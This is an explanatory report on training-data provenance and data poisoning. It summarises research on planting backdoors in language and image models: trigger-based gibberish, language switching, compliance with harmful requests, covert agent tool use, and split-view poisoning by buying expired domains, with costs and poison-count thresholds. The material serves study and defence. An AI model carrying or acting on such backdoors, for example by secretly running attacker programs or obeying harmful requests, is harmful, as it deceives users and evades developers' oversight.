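# Training-Data Provenance and the Poisoning of AI Models

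## What is training-data provenance, and what are poisoning and backdoors?

Training-data provenance is the record of where an AI model's training data came from, who has handled or changed it, and what legal basis the developer has for using it. The models behind chatbots and image generators learn from billions of web pages and pictures, nearly all made by strangers, and the records for most of this material are sparse. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken*, describe developers bundling sources together without tracking where each began or what its creator intended. They conclude that the existing tools for keeping such records each cover only part of the problem. Records are also sparse for music models. In *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026), 43 of the 105 table rows that record training sources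 contain only a code for undisclosed, in-house or web-collected data.

These gaps matter for security as well as to copyright holders. Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that a model trained on them behaves as the attacker wants. It can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen word, phrase or image pattern, called the trigger. The attacker first has to get the examples into a training set, and Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that a vast research literature had assumed attackers could do this. How hard it is depends on who controls the data between the website and the model.

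### How a web page becomes training data

Suppose a hobbyist publishes a page comparing the areas of US states, with a captioned map. As the site owner, the hobbyist controls the text, the picture and the domain name, and can change any of them at any time. The site owner also controls robots.txt, a small file that lists which parts of the site each crawler, or automated visitor, may fetch. The rules can differ by crawler. Common Crawl gives as examples Google's search crawler Googlebot, its own CCBot and OpenAI's GPTBot, and notes that site owners commonly use the file to opt out of AI training. Nothing enforces robots.txt, though Longpre and colleagues observe that the major search engines have historically respected it. They also note that the format offers only a yes or a no, so a site owner can't use it to allow "non-commercial models only".

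Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, is likely to visit the hobbyist's page. Common Crawl is a non-profit organisation that copies part of the web and gives the copy away, and a large share of the text used to train language models passes through its archives. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the collection as a sample, usually a random subset of each site's pages. Common Crawl publishes a new archive roughly every month. According to its *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), that month's archive took two weeks to gather and holds 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, including 0.7 billion from addresses the crawler had never visited.

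Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, cannot always detect when a site restricts access to its pages. Greg Lindahl, replying for Common Crawl to a question on its mailing list (Nayak, 2025, *Inquiry Regarding Web Crawling Practices and Access Permissions*), wrote that CCBot always obeys robots.txt and never tries to log in. However, some paywalls work only in browsers that run JavaScript. Lindahl wrote that CCBot will not detect such a paywall if the site's owner has not also blocked the crawler in robots.txt.

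The developer, the organisation that trains the model, then processes the data. Most developers keep this stage private, but *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, documents it in full. The developers began with 104 Common Crawl archives containing 252.6 billion documents. Their software removed the page code and kept the text. Filters then discarded pages from blocklisted addresses, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols, repetition or spam phrases, and pages in languages other than English. That left 38.8 billion documents. Deduplication, the removal of exact copies, near copies and repeated passages, cut the number to 9.7 billion. The software kept the most recently crawled page from each group of near copies.

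Classifiers then sorted the remaining pages into 24 topics and scored each page's quality by how closely it resembled texts the developers had chosen as good examples. Low-scoring pages could be removed, and the best could appear in the training mix up to seven times. The final mix contained 5.93 trillion tokens (word fragments), 76.1% of them from Common Crawl.

All of these steps assess the text's form (its length, language, repetition and style), and none checks facts, so the hobbyist's page can pass the filters with a wrong figure for Texas if it is written in clean English prose. Other pipelines work similarly. *CORTEX* (2026), which presents a newer web corpus, compares its preparation steps with those of four well-known corpora. All five identify the language and remove duplicates, but only CORTEX extracts metadata such as the publication date.

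In pretraining, the developer trains the model to predict the next token across the whole mix, which gives the model its general knowledge. The developer then fine-tunes the model (also called post-training) on much smaller sets of example conversations and preferred answers, to make it follow instructions and decline harmful requests. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) compares the two stages as targets. Poison in the fine-tuning data has a stronger effect, but companies often check that data by hand, while a pretraining set is too large for anyone to read.

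Many organisations build on a model that someone else pretrained, so they take on the risk of whatever was in its training data. The US National Security Agency and its partners, including Britain's and Australia's cybersecurity centres, stress this risk in their guidance *AI Data Security* (2025).

### Lists of links and stored copies

The hobbyist's map can reach a model by another route that involves more people. Many large collections of captioned images are link-list datasets, in which a maintainer publishes the web address and caption of each picture but not the picture itself. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to storage cost, privacy and copyright. LAION-5B, for example, is a list of five billion addresses with captions, and the images behind them would fill several hundred terabytes.

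Anyone who wants to train on such a list must download every picture themselves, often with a third-party tool. The caption stays as the maintainer recorded it, but the picture is whatever the server returns at download time, and that depends on who controls the address by then. This allows split-view poisoning, in which an attacker changes what a listed address returns after the dataset is published.

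A snapshot dataset avoids that problem because it stores a copy of the content at a given time, so every user downloads the same text. Common Crawl's archives are snapshots, and so are the copies of Wikipedia that its operators publish twice a month. But a snapshot preserves whatever was on the page at that moment, including malicious edits. Making such an edit just before the snapshot is taken is called frontrunning poisoning. Snapshots can also stay in use for a long time. Olmo 3 came out in November 2025 with Wikipedia text from no later than March 2023, so a mistake that editors corrected in April 2023 could still have been in its training data.

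### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines poisoning as deliberately injecting crafted malicious samples into a training dataset to manipulate the model's behaviour. Poisoning differs in timing from most other attacks on AI, which feed misleading input to a model that is already trained.

For example, someone might publish many pages of imitation conversations in which a made-up phrase gets a reply of random characters. A developer then collects these pages along with the other training data for a cooking assistant. The trained assistant gives good recipes but replies with gibberish when a user types the phrase. The planted pages are the poisoned data, the learned gibberish response is the backdoor, and the phrase is the trigger.

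Zhang and colleagues ran essentially this experiment. They pretrained language models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, mixed in poisoned conversations of that kind, and then fine-tuned the models into ordinary chatbots. The poisoned models produced gibberish in up to 100% of cases when the prompt contained the trigger. Without it, they were indistinguishable from clean models on a standard measure of fluency. A developer who tests such a model in the usual way, without knowing the trigger phrase, would probably find nothing wrong.

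Triggers can be much less conspicuous than a made-up phrase. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have used whole sentences and even writing styles as triggers in text, and patterns too faint to see as triggers in images. In BadNets, one of the earliest demonstrations (2017), researchers added a small visible mark to some training images and changed the labels on those images. The trained model classified clean images correctly but misclassified any image with the mark.

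Other poisoning needs no trigger, and some of it only makes a model perform worse. An attacker might relabel some of the spam in a filter's training data as legitimate, and Zhao and colleagues cite experiments in which relabeling a small fraction of the data markedly reduced detection. Ordinary testing tends to reveal this kind of damage, but only after the developer has paid for the training.

Poisoning can also change what a model says about one subject without affecting its other answers, which Zhang and colleagues call belief manipulation. Their poisoned conversations always gave the wrong answer to certain factual comparisons, or always recommended one brand of product over another. One fine-tuned model told a user that Texas covers 121,500 square miles and California 126,500, although Texas is much larger. Belief manipulation affects more people than a backdoor because everyone who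 asks about the topic gets the false answer, but anyone who knows the right answer can spot it.

Security researchers classify these attacks slightly differently. NIST, the US standards agency, lists availability poisoning (which degrades a model), targeted poisoning and backdoor poisoning separately in a 2023 report, since replaced by a newer edition. Belief manipulation is closest to targeted poisoning. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish attack is a backdoor because it depends on a trigger, although they call it "denial of service", which suggests a model that has stopped working.

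### Four questions in one word

People who ask about a file's provenance may want to know where it came from (origin), whether it has changed since (integrity), whether a developer may use it (permission), or whether its content is honest (honesty). Each question needs its own evidence, and answering one does little to answer the others.

Evidence of origin can be as simple as a web address and a crawl date, but a digital signature is stronger. The signer combines the file with a secret key to produce a short code, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the code was made from that exact file with that secret key. The NSA and its partners recommend signing the original version of a dataset and having each person who revises it sign the revision. A valid signature shows that the holder of the key vouched for the file, but not that the holder is careful or well-meaning.

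The basic tool for checking integrity is the cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, which changes if even one bit of the file changes. A maintainer can publish the hash of every picture on a list, and a downloader can discard any picture that no longer matches. This method needs a trusted first version to compare against. NSA and its partners point out that raw web crawls have no such version, because nobody reviewed the pages in the first place. The word "integrity" can also be confusing, because the US intelligence glossary that their guidance quotes uses it both for data that people can trust because of its history and for data that has not changed unexpectedly in transit, and a hash can test only the second.

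Deciding whether there is permission to train on data takes a legal judgement about licences, site terms, robots.txt and copyright law. Even good documentation does not settle the question. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* warns that its codes for training sources describe what documentation exists and are not findings of legality. Longpre and colleagues likewise treat tools for authenticity and tools for consent as separate, since a creator can give or withhold permission to train on a photograph whether or not it is signed.

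Honesty is the hardest of the four to establish, and it matters most for poisoning. It covers more than accuracy. The gibberish conversations in the cooking example make no false claims, yet their author wrote them to steer a model and passed them off as ordinary chat. Content Credentials, signed records of origin and editing that follow a standard from the industry coalition C2PA, do not establish honesty. According to a description quoted in the guidance from NSA and its partners, this metadata alone cannot show "whether a piece of content is 'true'".

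Suppose the hobbyist with the page about US states is the attacker. The hobbyist writes that California is larger than Texas, signs the page, publishes its hash, allows every crawler in robots.txt and adds a licence that permits AI training. A careful developer checks the page's origin, integrity and permission, and confirms who published it, that it hasn't changed since, and that its use is allowed. The page passes all three checks even though it is poison. A single page would probably do little to a large model, but a thousand pages like it would pass the same checks.

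Sound data can also fail these tests. A photograph that a web host recompresses to save space will fail its hash check but is still harmless. An atlas scanned without permission may have every area right. A developer who kept only files that passed the first three tests would lose a good deal of sound data and still admit the hobbyist's page.

It is less clear what could count as evidence of honesty in a web crawl. The NSA and its partners suggest looking for agreement, for example by trusting an image's caption only when the same pair appears on many different websites, since an attacker would then have to control many of them. This makes an attack harder but doesn't catch errors that sites copied from one another. The comparison also has to happen before deduplication, which Olmo 3's developers acknowledge discards the count of how often a document appeared. That count is one of the few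 signs of how widely other sites had repeated the document.

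## How much poisoned data does it take to change a model?

A few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to plant a simple backdoor, even in a model trained on hundreds of billions of tokens. Before experiments published in October 2025 showed this, researchers studying pretraining poisoning measured an attacker's strength as a percentage of the training data, which made large models look safer than small ones. More complicated behaviours seem to need more poisoned data. Later training removes some backdoors but not others.

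### The percentage assumption

Zhang and colleagues let their attacker control 0.1% of the training tokens, or a billion tokens in every trillion. They argued that an attacker could reach this share through Wikipedia alone. Carlini and colleagues had estimated that well-timed edits could alter at least 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, and Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of the data for the first OLMo models. An attacker could therefore alter about 0.27% of the whole dataset on these figures.

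Zhang and colleagues also trained models at ever smaller poisoning rates to find the lower limit of their gibberish attack. The attack worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%, and it was still clearly effective at 0.001%, or ten tokens in a million.

However, all the models in the experiment were trained on the same 100 billion tokens. A share of 0.001% was therefore always a million tokens, so the experiment could not show whether the share or the amount of poisoned data mattered. In practice, developers train larger models on more data, and a common rule of thumb (the "Chinchilla-optimal" amount) is about 20 tokens per parameter. If the share matters, an attacker has to plant more text to poison a larger model. For Olmo 3's mix of 5.93 trillion tokens, 0.1% would be nearly six billion tokens.

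### 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while the models and datasets grew. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained all four sizes on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, and the two smaller ones also on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. For each of these eight combinations of model and dataset size, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data, and they ran each setup with three random seeds.

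The researchers used Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor. Each poisoned document started with the opening of an ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. To test a model, they gave it the beginnings of 300 texts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote next. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity was more than 50 higher when the trigger was present.

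The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. With 500, the backdoor also appeared at about the same point in training in all the models.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. That is 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model. For the 600-million-parameter model, which normally trained on 12 billion tokens, the same documents made up 0.0035%. The attack worked about equally well on both models, even though the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller for the larger one. If the attack had required poisoning 0.1% of the largest dataset, an attacker would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of that length.

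Two opposing effects could produce this constant. Extra clean data may dilute the poison, while larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, and in the main comparison data and model size grew together. The runs at half and double the usual data help separate the two effects, because clean data grew fourfold while model size stayed the same. The attack still worked in those runs, although fourfold is a modest range. The fine-tuning experiments in the same paper cover a much wider one.

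### Language switching and fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also tried a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. To save money, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a copy saved halfway through its original run. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. The backdoor's success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had processed, and the share made little difference.

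The number of poisoned examples needed depended somewhat on how they were spread across training batches. A model processes a batch of examples (1,024 at a time for Pythia) and then adjusts its weights once, which is called a gradient step. When the researchers packed more poisoned examples into each batch, the attack needed more of them in total. They suggest that a model has to take a certain number of sequential gradient steps on poisoned data before it learns the backdoor. A hundred poisoned examples produce only one such step if they are all in one batch, but many if they are spread over many batches. The researchers left this hypothesis for others to test. Poisoned examples from a web crawl would probably be spread thinly across batches.

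For fine-tuning, the team used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, and planted a backdoor that makes it comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. They increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and saw little change in how much poison the attack needed. They fitted a formula to these runs, in which *k* is the number of poisoned examples and *n* the size of the dataset:

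success rate = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*k*)

As *k* grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches 86% for any *n*. By this formula, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit the same runs.

The number of poisoned examples needed depends on how the developer trains the model. When GPT-3.5-turbo was taught to switch languages through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, it took between 20 and 90 poisoned examples for the attack to succeed more than 80% of the time. More were needed at lower learning rates, which move the model's weights less at each training step.

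### Behaviours that need more poison

Other teams have found the same pattern with different thresholds. Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, fine-tuned models on harmful requests that ended in a trigger word, each answered only with "Sure". The attack's effect levelled off after about 50 such examples, for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models of 1 billion to 8 billion parameters.

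*SilentCall* (2026) reports a much higher threshold for a backdoor that makes an AI agent (a model that can operate software) use a tool without the user's knowledge. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, and success became common only from about 1,000. Below that threshold, the attack failed even where poisoned examples made up about 49% of the data, so their share again explained little. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on the random seed. The number of poisoned examples needed may therefore be nearly constant for one behaviour and one training method, but it differs between behaviours by a factor of 20 or more.

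The gap may be larger still in pretraining. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and turned them into agents that type commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent run a program the attacker chose. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the program at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was one that occurs naturally in users' requests, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string.

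Hu and colleagues then reduced the poison for the rare-string version to 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. That is ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed, although the documents were shorter and the total token count was similar. The attack worked on 1.4% of prompts, again counting a prompt if at least one of 32 attempts succeeded. This was a single run, and a run with twenty times as much poison scored only 0.8%, so neither number is reliable. Still, it would be a mistake to assume that 250 documents could make an agent run hostile code.

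How the documents were written also mattered. At the 0.1% rate, documents that stated the planted rule in ordinary prose had a 92.7% success rate, while imitation conversations had a 3.2% success rate. Success also rose with model size, from 13.1% for the smallest model to 92.7% for the largest, on the same data. This supports the idea that larger models learn from fewer examples, but it does not test whether the number of examples required stays constant as the dataset grows, because the dataset size was fixed.

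### When clean data helps the attacker

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found cases in fine-tuning where clean data makes the poison stronger. On the percentage view, clean data should weaken the poison, and on the constant-number view it should make no difference. The researchers instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, which contained no German words. They then trained a second copy of the model on these lists. Every request in the poisoned set came from a user with the same first name, which served as the trigger. Earlier research had shown that a model can pick up a trait from such data if it started out identical to the model that wrote the data.

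After training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone, the second model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists, written for other users by a model without the German instruction, it answered in German for 72% of the prompts that contained the name and for none of the others. When they instead used up to twenty times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones, at most 4% of its answers were in German.

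Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. Every poisoned example contains both the number task and the trigger name, so the data fix only the sum of the two weights that link them to German. A model that puts most of the weight on the number task will answer ordinary questions normally. The clean examples contain the task without the German trait, which pushes the task's weight towards zero, so the trigger's weight has to account for the German.

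The share of poisoned data matters, but a larger share does not always produce a larger effect. In datasets of 30,000 lists, the effect peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the data was poisoned and vanished when all of it was. A minimum number of poisoned examples is still necessary. In a similar experiment that gave a model a 19th-century manner, cutting the poisoned examples from 600 to 100 at the same dataset size reduced the effect from 77.3% to 7.7%. These results come from fine-tuning with closely matched clean data, and unrelated clean data weakened the effect. A web crawl contains far more unrelated text, so it is unclear how far the results apply to pretraining. They do suggest that a developer who tests a suspicious batch of data on its own could wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

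### Medical misinformation

Misinformation spread through a model's answers is harder to measure than a backdoor. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues replaced 0.001% of the tokens in The Pile, a popular training dataset, with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors, yet they scored as well as clean models on standard medical benchmarks. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, Alber and colleagues describe replacing one million of 100 billion tokens with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation. The articles cost US$5 to generate, and harmful content rose by 4.8%.

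This shift is small compared with a backdoor that works almost every time, though like any manipulated belief it needs no trigger. The result also does little to settle whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters more, since the same experiment can be described as 2,000 articles or as 0.001% of the data. Share may matter more for beliefs than for backdoors, because a false claim about vaccines competes with many true ones, while no honest document contradicts a made-up trigger that appears nowhere else in the data. The relevant figure may be the attacker's share of the documents on that subject, which can be large for an obscure subject even when the total amount of poisoned data is tiny.

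Alber and colleagues also tested a remedy that checks a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between medical concepts. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* gives its precision as 81.3%, so nearly one in five of its warnings was a false alarm.

### Survival through later training

A backdoor from pretraining is useful to an attacker only if it survives everything the developer does afterwards. Souly and colleagues found that further pretraining on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. How quickly it weakened varied with how they had mixed in the poison, though every version had worked almost perfectly at first. In the fine-tuning experiments, training on 100,000 clean examples after the poisoned ones reduced the backdoor's success rate nearly to zero.

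They also simulated safety training by training the poisoned models on German questions with English answers. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples reduced the attack's success rate to below 30%, and for Pythia a larger set reduced it almost to zero. This is an easy case for the defender, because the training directly opposed the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know what the backdoor does can't design such examples.

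That difference may explain much of the conflicting evidence. Three of Zhang and colleagues' four attacks survived both stages of post-training, which were fine-tuning on example conversations and then direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. These were the gibberish backdoor, a backdoor that made the model repeat its private instructions, and the manipulated beliefs. Ordinary safety training overwrote the fourth attack, which was meant to make the model obey harmful requests. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) likewise reports that clean DPO deactivated a backdoor planted among examples of refusing harmful requests. Safety training routinely covers harmful requests but rarely, if ever, covers gibberish after a strange phrase.

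Hu and colleagues' results fit this account. Their strongest backdoor worked on 92.0% of prompts after fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. None of that clean training concerned the planted command. *Sleeper Agents* (2024) is a possible exception. In that paper, Hubinger and colleagues found that safety training often failed to remove backdoors, particularly in larger models. However, they had planted those backdoors by fine-tuning, so the paper does not show what happens to poison from a web crawl.

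Later training can also make a backdoor stronger. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) found that clean reinforcement learning made a nearly dormant backdoor activate 13% to 30% of the time on unfamiliar test prompts, up from at most 0.2%. A more weakly planted backdoor stayed dormant.

None of these experiments used a few hundred documents to produce a harmful behaviour that survived full post-training, the combination that would worry developers most. Souly and colleagues did not post-train their 250-document gibberish models, and they state that they did not demonstrate a successful end-to-end attack. Their largest dataset was also about a twenty-third the size of Olmo 3's, so the claim that 250 documents would suffice for today's largest models is an extrapolation.

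The pretraining experiments also begin with the poisoned documents already in the training set, so they do not measure how many would get past a developer's filters.

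## How can a dataset made of web links be changed after it is published?

A link-list dataset contains the addresses of pictures rather than the pictures themselves, so whoever controls a listed address can change what later users download. An attacker can do this without breaking into a website, because many of the listed sites have closed and anyone can buy their old domain names. Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker using this form of split-view poisoning could have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a list of roughly 400 million captioned pictures, for about $60 a year.

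### Why maintainers publish links

Collections of this size are published as links at least as much because of copyright as because storage is expensive. *Embedding Geometries of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* (2024) gives copyright as the reason that datasets of captioned images usually contain only links. *Theia* (2026) gives copyright and bandwidth as the reasons that Incidents1M, a collection of labelled images, also contains only links.

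A maintainer who publishes links does not have to distribute copies of other people's pictures. The non-profit LAION relied on this distinction when the press reported in December 2023 that LAION-5B contained links to illegal images. It replied that its datasets offer only links to the public web, "with no images" (LAION, 2023). It added that it had never distributed image content and was not responsible for what the links lead to (LAION, 2024). *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) describes a person who found their own medical records through LAION-5B and asked for their removal. One of the dataset's creators answered that the website hosting the images was responsible.

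Links benefit photographers and the people in the pictures. If a website takes a picture down, later downloads of the dataset will not include it, although the caption stays on the list. But the website can also replace the picture, so using links as a precaution against copyright and privacy claims helped create the weakness.

Maintainers can avoid the problem by storing the pictures themselves, if they are free to do so. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes a dataset that keeps its own copies, which is possible because the images are in the public domain. The paper notes that other people can change what open-web links return, so a list of links would need regular monitoring to be comparably stable. Stored copies prevent split-view poisoning but not frontrunning, in which the attacker changes the content just before the maintainer copies it.

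### Buying an expired domain

Suppose the hobbyist's captioned map of US states is on one of these lists. When the maintainer compiled the list, software downloaded the map and checked it. For LAION-5B, according to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025), the software discarded small or malformed images and measured how well each remaining image matched its caption. The maintainer then published the map's address and caption.

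A year later the hobbyist loses interest and stops paying for the domain name. Once the registration lapses, anyone can register the domain. An attacker finds the map's address on the public list, buys the domain and puts a different picture at the same address. When a developer next downloads the dataset, the downloading tool fetches the attacker's picture and stores it with the hobbyist's old caption. The maintainer's checks don't prevent this because they were done on the original map.

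The attacker does not need to know when anyone will download the dataset, since every download after the purchase gets the new picture. Carlini and colleagues cite other attacks in which criminals bought expired domains that had belonged to banks, or had hosted code that other websites still loaded, to steal data or spread malicious software.

Carlini and colleagues assumed an attacker with little skill or money who knows only what is in the published list. The attacker controls the images at some addresses but cannot edit captions or add links. They also assumed that the maintainer and the makers of the downloading tool are honest, but that the developer does not check whether the files have changed. They did not consider hacking a live website or intercepting unencrypted traffic, which would give an attacker more options.

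### How much was for sale

To estimate how much of a dataset an attacker could buy, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain name in ten datasets in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups showed that the name did not exist, and as buyable if a registrar also listed it for sale. They excluded domains held by squatters, who buy lapsed names to resell them, because buying from a squatter is often slow and expensive. They then calculated how much of each dataset $1,000 would buy, starting with the domains with the most images per dollar.

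| Dataset | Released | Images listed | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| Conceptual Captions | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% |
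| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% |

An attacker could control the smallest percentage of images in the newest and largest lists, but not the smallest number. For $1,000, an attacker could control about 600 images in FaceScrub and about 230,000 in LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B. If the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, as Souly and colleagues found for text, LAION-2B-en is the better target.

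Older lists generally have more expired domains, but a new list is not safe either. The research team checked COYO-700M on the day it came out, 30 August 2022. Expired domains costing less than $1,000 in total already accounted for 0.1% of its images. Its maintainers had spent nearly a year collecting the data, and some of the first sites they visited had expired by the time they finished.

The $60 figure uses domain prices from July 2023. 0.01% of LAION-400M is about 40,000 images, so the cost is roughly 0.15 cents per image per year.

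### How many people would have downloaded the poison

Buying an expired domain affects only the people who download the dataset afterwards. To count them, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset, three with the most images and three chosen at random, and logged requests from August 2022 onwards. They answered every image request with a "not found" error, so they poisoned nobody's data.

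The domains received about 15 million requests a month, many of them from ordinary web crawlers. To exclude these, the researchers counted an internet (IP) address as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on their domains, including some from all six, and if at least half of its requests to those domains were for images in the dataset. For Conceptual Captions, 64 of the 2,401 addresses a month met both conditions. Across all the datasets, the researchers counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned.

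This is probably an undercount, because a download split between several machines would fail the 90% condition. The requests for Conceptual 12M also tended to arrive in the order of the published list. That order is random, so the requests almost certainly came from someone working through the list.

People seldom downloaded the billion-image lists in full and more often used smaller selections such as LAION-Aesthetics. It comes almost entirely from LAION-2B-en. According to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026), Stability AI's researchers used it to pretrain the earliest versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Anyone who buys a domain on the parent list also controls its images in every selection that links to them.

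### Can images alone poison a model?

Earlier experiments had let the attacker write the captions as well as choose the images. Carlini and colleagues tested a weaker attacker, who could change only the images, by training a CLIP model on LAION-400M. CLIP learns to match images with text, and it can classify an image by finding the label that fits it best. The researchers made all the changes in their own copy of the dataset.

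Their first attack tried to make the model put one particular picture in the wrong category. They chose ten categories, such as apples, and an unrelated picture for each. For apples, they found 1,000 images that had "apple" in their captions and were hosted on domains they could buy. They replaced all of these images with the unrelated picture, so the model repeatedly saw it described as an apple. The attack succeeded for 60% of the pictures.

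The second attack targeted the filter that Stable Diffusion uses to block unsafe images. The researchers took ten harmless pictures and placed each under 1,000 captions that LAION's data marked as unsafe. The paper reports a success rate above 90% in its main text and 90% in its appendix. The appendix figure would mean that the filter wrongly flagged nine of the ten pictures.

The test needed 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of LAION-400M, with captions about one subject. Getting these was harder than getting any 1,000 of the 40,000 images that $60 a year could buy, because those 40,000 were whatever pictures were on the cheapest domains. The researchers chose their ten categories because cheap domains offered enough suitable captions, and they allowed a budget of $1,000 for each of the two attacks. An attacker interested in a rarer subject might not find enough captions at any price.

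The test has other limits. The researchers trained one model with all 20 sets of replacements at once, so its training data included about 20,000 poisoned images, or 0.005% of the total. Ten pictures per attack is also a small sample. Because each set was 1,000 copies of one picture, a developer who removed duplicates after downloading would probably have caught the copies, though an attacker could respond by varying them slightly. Removing duplicates was not a standard step for these lists, since one estimate put the number of duplicate images in LAION-5B at 700 million.

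Earlier work had poisoned a CLIP model with about 300 images, or 0.01% of a three-million-image dataset. LAION-400M is more than 100 times larger, yet 1,000 images per target were often enough, even when the attacker could not control the captions. This fits the pattern that Souly and colleagues later found in text, where the number of poisoned examples needed does not grow in proportion to the dataset.

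Someone who controls only images could also plant a backdoor. In an experiment in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025), researchers poisoned 0.07% of the Conceptual Captions dataset by adding a small patch to images whose captions already mentioned the target, a banana. They left every caption unchanged. One type of CLIP model then classified 95% of test pictures with the patch as bananas, but another type did so for only 19%. For $1,000, an attacker could have bought expired domains hosting 0.08% of the dataset's images, but very few of those images would have had captions about bananas, so this backdoor would have been much harder to plant that way than the percentages suggest.

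### The search for real attacks

Split-view poisoning had been possible for years, so Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already tried it. They searched for domains that had changed owners since the dataset's release and now returned different images.

Researchers had the original images for Conceptual Captions, and they checked every domain with more than ten images in the dataset for a lapsed registration and changed images. When they compared how the images looked, only one domain showed both signs. A squatter had bought it and returned an advertisement to every image request. An exact comparison of the files flagged two more domains, but the original owners still had both. Their registrations had lapsed temporarily, and the sites had re-encoded their images.

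For LAION-400M, the researchers compared the original release with copies they downloaded in April and August 2022. By August, 183 million images had changed, and 4.2 million of the 5.6 million domains had at least one changed image. That was too many to check by hand, so the researchers examined a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes. None of these looked malicious. Some had the same owner as before, some were for sale, and some had removed their images.

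This is good evidence against a large attack before August 2022, but the sample could have missed a small one, such as 1,000 images spread over many domains. The search also can't rule out attacks since 2023, when the paper made the method widely known.

### Hashes and what they cost

The paper appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024. Its reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing, so it reveals no flaw in established security methods. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset released in the previous decade lacked this protection.

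The intended protection is a published cryptographic hash for every image, which lets the downloading tool discard any picture that someone has replaced. Hashes are also compatible with the legal reasons for publishing links, because a hash does not contain the picture and a website can still take the picture down.

Checking hashes also rejects harmless changes, because websites constantly compress, resize and crop their images or upload sharper versions, and each change alters the hash. Carlini and colleagues measured the effect with the original Conceptual Captions files from 2018. Of the 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A developer who enforced the check would lose 1.8 million available images, nearly all of them presumably harmless, and keep a third of the original dataset. The maintainers of LAION-400M made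 their hashes optional because, by Carlini and colleagues' account, many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one.

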